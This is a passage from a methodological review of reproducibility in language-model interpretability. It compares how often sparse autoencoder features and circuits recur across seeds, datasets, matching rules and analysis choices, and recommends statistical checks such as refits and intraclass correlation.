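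The two papers draw opposite conclusions. Paulo and Belrose see a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of the features the model uses. Peng and colleagues think there is such a list, and that larger dictionaries recover more of it, starting with the most common features. As evidence, they report that 72.6% of the features in their 4,096-feature Gemini dictionary had a match in every larger one. The seed results fit either view, since both allow that common features could recur. On either view, the practical advice for someone making a claim about a particular feature is to check whether that feature recurs.

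Most of these studies kept the training data fixed. When Peng and colleagues trained SAE dictionaries of 16,384 features on different text datasets, between 26% and 59% of features matched. For principal components fitted to the same datasets, the median match rate was 1% and the highest was 15%. SAE features therefore depend on the dataset, but much less than principal components do.

Whether features recur also depends on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares small training runs with a reference run on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. At 50 million tokens, reconstruction was already about as good as in the reference run, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that the features would recur. These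 figures probably leave out the effect of a new seed. Two of the three matched pairs shown as examples in the paper have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs began from the same random weights.

### What counts as a match

The percentages depend on the matching rule. Paulo and Belrose use the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs the features of two dictionaries one to one to maximize the average cosine. They run it once on the encoder weights, which detect a feature, and once on the decoder weights, which give the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction. A feature counts as shared only if both runs give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. Peng and colleagues use only the decoder and find the largest possible set of one-to-one pairs with a cosine of at least 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues also use the decoder but let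 several features match the same partner, though one-to-one pairing gave them nearly the same set of matched features.

Two studies of the same layer of Pythia-70M reported very different shares of stable features. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, called a feature stable if it had a decoder match in both of two other runs, and found that 64% of features were stable. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, applied the strict rule across three seeds and found that under 2% were stable.

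| Study | Model and number of features | Rule | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 | Encoder and decoder agree | 30% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings, 32,768 | Decoder, one to one | 54.5% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | Decoder, in at least 95% of 95 runs | About half |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192 | Decoder, in both of two runs | 64% |
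| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M, 16,384 | Encoder and decoder agree | Under 2% |

The matching rule explains only part of the gap between the last two rows, because fewer than 10% of Jedryszek and Crook's features had even a decoder match. Their dictionaries were twice as wide, and the length of training may have differed. In Lim and colleagues' runs, 15% of the features they could classify were stable after 50 million training tokens, rising to 76% after a billion. With 256 active features per input instead of 64, only 3.4% of all features were stable after a billion tokens. A share of matching features therefore means little unless the paper gives the matching rule, dictionary width, sparsity and amount of training.

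The number of runs matters when testing whether an individual feature recurs. A feature with a 70% chance of recurring in each run would appear in both of two other runs 49% of the time, but would almost never appear in at least 95% of 95 runs.

Chance matches are not a concern at a threshold of 0.7, since no feature had a match when Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one of the dictionaries. But a cosine of 0.7 means that a feature's direction can differ by 46° between dictionaries and still count as a match, which is a lot for a geometric claim. Suppose two features are 60° apart, and in the next dictionary each has moved to a cosine of 0.7 with its old direction, independently of the other. The cosine between them falls from 0.5 to about 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.245, an angle of 76°. Both features count as stable, but the angle between them has changed by 16°. Anyone who reports an angle between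 two SAE features should recompute it in every dictionary where both recur, and report how often one of them is missing.

### When the directions vary but the subspace doesn't

Suppose a model represents a concept in a plane, with activations spread around a circle. A standard SAE can't have negative feature activations, so it needs at least three directions to cover the plane. One run might choose directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another might choose 60°, 180° and 300°. The closest pairs are 60° apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so no feature in one run has a match in the other. The two dictionaries still span the same plane and can reconstruct the same activations.

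More data wouldn't determine which directions are right. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a dictionary trained on part of a dataset and one trained on all of it converge to the same features as the dataset grows, but only if every best solution has the same features. In the plane, many sets of directions can be about equally good, much as latent positions are identified only up to a rotation. A claim about the plane can still be well defined even if claims about individual directions in it are not.

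Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of them confined to a shared plane and the other 80 spread through 32 dimensions. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The dictionary features for the 20 in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, although the subspace they spanned was more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

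In GPT-2, the unstable features also occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones. The leading directions of one run's unstable features accounted for a second run's unstable features almost as well as the second run's own leading directions did. This is weaker evidence of a shared subspace than it sounds, because the subspace has an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, and a random 450-dimensional subspace would capture 59% of the squared length of an average direction. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises from a choice of directions within a shared subspace.

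The test is much more informative for a small subspace, such as the plane in which the days of the week form a circle. Two random planes in 768 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so projecting a typical direction in one onto the other keeps only 0.3% of its squared length. A researcher who found the circle with an SAE could refit the SAE with five seeds, repeat the search for groups of related features each time, and measure the principal angles between the resulting planes. If the angles are small, the researcher can reasonably make claims about the plane even if no single feature recurs. If the search finds the circle in only two of five runs, the researcher should report that too.

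### Making dictionaries more stable

One option is to use a different type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues mostly used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active, but the older design, which penalises total activation, was far more stable. In GPT-2, 81% of its features recurred in nearly every run, compared with 52% for TopK at similar sparsity. However, its reconstructions were worse, explaining 83% of the variance instead of 89%.

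Jedryszek and Crook kept TopK and added a penalty on the squared weights. The share of strictly matched features rose from under 2% to about 35%, counting only features still in use. But the penalty eliminated about 90% of the features, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 at the sparsity where they gave counts. A 35% share of these would be about 600 features, compared with about 330 for 2% of the original dictionary. The number of reproducible features therefore roughly doubled, which is a real gain but proportionally smaller than the rise in their share. They suspect that training a smaller dictionary would achieve much of the same effect.

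Pooling avoids the loss in reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and had far fewer unstable features, although some features became less stable during the final training. The method requires several training runs, but they found that a modest number was enough.

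A dictionary can be stable without being correct. For example, using the same seed twice gives perfect agreement. A penalty or constraint reduces the variance of the estimated directions, but it can also bias every run in the same way. Researchers therefore need other evidence, such as a comparison with untrained networks. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, most of the stable features disappeared, although automatic feature descriptions could still score highly.

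### Variation from analysis choices

The best measurements of how much analysis choices matter come from interpretability studies that don't measure geometry, but the three described next have designs that would also work for geometric claims.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) studied circuits, which are small sets of connections that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. When they redrew the prompts with a bootstrap, the average overlap was 0.56. Changing the method's settings could lower the overlap much further. In one task, a circuit found with different settings had an overlap of only 0.086 with the most typical circuit. They tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 under the bootstrap as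 the minimum for calling a circuit stable. That would be a useful check on sampling error, but a circuit could pass it and still depend on the settings.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven choices at once, taking every option from published software and fixing the analysis plan in advance. The study covers one model, GPT-2 small, and one task. Combining 1,320 runs of circuit discovery with different metrics and thresholds gave 15,840 versions of the analysis, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale turned each circuit into a standard statement about which layers matter and how many components are involved. Two versions gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers and the second most common to late layers.

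Part of this disagreement comes from circuits of different sizes. When only circuits of equal size were compared, the disagreement rate for statements about layers alone was 27%. The percentages also depend on which options remained, since one of the four metrics supplied 52% of the circuits. Standardising the metric lowered the disagreement from 73.2% to 59.4%, while standardising the sample of prompts lowered it by only 0.1 percentage points. In this case, resampling only the prompts would have missed nearly all the variation.

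van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, examined the automatic descriptions that language models write for SAE features, and the scores that other language models give those descriptions. They used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

V(between features)/[V(between features) + V(within features)].

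The reliability of feature scores is near 1 if features keep their scores when the analysis is repeated, and near 0 if the scores are mostly noise. For one scoring method on Pythia-160M, reliability was about zero when the example texts were redrawn. In a separate breakdown, the random draw of texts accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. Average scores often looked stable even when the scores of individual features didn't.

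Intraclass correlation would suit angles too. Suppose a researcher estimates 20 concept directions in each of five models, which gives 190 pairwise angles per model. The average angle could be the same in every model even if the individual angles differ between models. An intraclass correlation across the 190 pairs would show whether concepts that are close together in one model are also close in the others.

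Analysis choices can also reverse geometric results, as clipping large activations did in Shi and colleagues' comparison of vision and language models. Researchers can't try every combination, but they could list the few choices they were unsure about and report the result for each.

### Model families with several seeds

Few researchers can afford to train a language model ten times, so most rely on released families of training runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) is the largest public family for models that predict the next token. It has ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with 154 saved checkpoints per run. The seed changes the initial weights and the composition of the training batches. The paper also lists 25 runs of BERT and ten of GPT-2 from other groups, as well as ten runs of Llama-2-7B that are not public.

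Runs at the same model size usually had similar accuracy, but on two science benchmarks their individual answers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.5. Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers, and both had sudden spikes in training loss. An interval based on a normal distribution works badly with such runs, so researchers should show every run and decide in advance whether to exclude any.

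Few geometric results seem to have been checked on several seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven linguistic properties and measured the angle between the subspaces that the probes used at consecutive checkpoints. The angle was around 20° by the end of training, and it changed in a similar way across seeds and model sizes. These angles measure how quickly the geometry changes within a run, but not how much it differs between runs.

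*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) used CKA to compare 25 trained models from several seeds and training datasets. Two untrained networks scored 0.674 with each other, averaged over the later layers. Bias from the small sample can explain at most about half of that score, given the networks' participation ratios of 62 to 83 and the test set of 243 sentences. The rest presumably reflects properties of the sentences, such as length and shared words, that random weights preserve. Agreement between models trained from different seeds has to exceed this level before it suggests that training led them to the same geometry.

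*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found that two-dimensional maps of four small models had the same overall shape across seeds. The paper compared the maps by eye, and they show the responses of parts of the model to particular tokens in the training data, rather than activations. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) used nine released seeds of the smallest Pythia model to recheck a result about attention heads first found in single runs. The same procedure would work for a geometric claim, such as the claim that the months form a closed loop, as long as the small models represent the concept.

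### Cost, and what to do with only one model

Refitting a dictionary takes much less compute than retraining the model. Retraining Pythia-410M would take roughly two or three thousand times as many operations as fitting one of the SAEs that Lim and colleagues trained on it. One pass of text through the model can also provide activations for several dictionaries. For a claim about SAE features in a single model, five refits should usually be feasible.

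Researchers who can't refit a dictionary, perhaps because they only have a published one, can still estimate which features are likely to recur. Lim and colleagues predicted stability from six statistics of a single run. Their classifier ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time. The best single statistic was a feature's closeness to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary, which achieved 82%. To their surprise, features in crowded regions recurred more often than isolated ones.

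The real accuracy is probably lower, because they left out features that matched in only one of the two other runs, which are presumably the hardest to predict. The classifier transferred well to larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 its accuracy was 41%, worse than guessing, but rose to 77% after they rescaled the statistics to suit the new model. The classifier's ranking could help researchers choose which features to study, but it can't replace a refit when a claim depends on one feature.

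If only one trained model exists, the simplest solution is to limit the claim to that model. The researcher then only needs to resample prompts and refit the dictionary or probe. Checkpoints from late in the same run are a poor substitute for new seeds, because they share almost all of their training.

For a broader claim, she could use the spread across seeds of a smaller model. Suppose a large model has a similarity score of 0.66, and ten seeds of Pythia-410M have a standard deviation of 0.04 on the same measure. If the spread is the same at both sizes, the 95% interval for the average over retrainings of the large model is 0.66 ± 2.26 × 0.04, or 0.57 to 0.75. That assumption is hard to check. Van der Wal and colleagues found similar trends across sizes, but the only outlying runs were at the largest size, which suggests that the spread could be greater in larger models.
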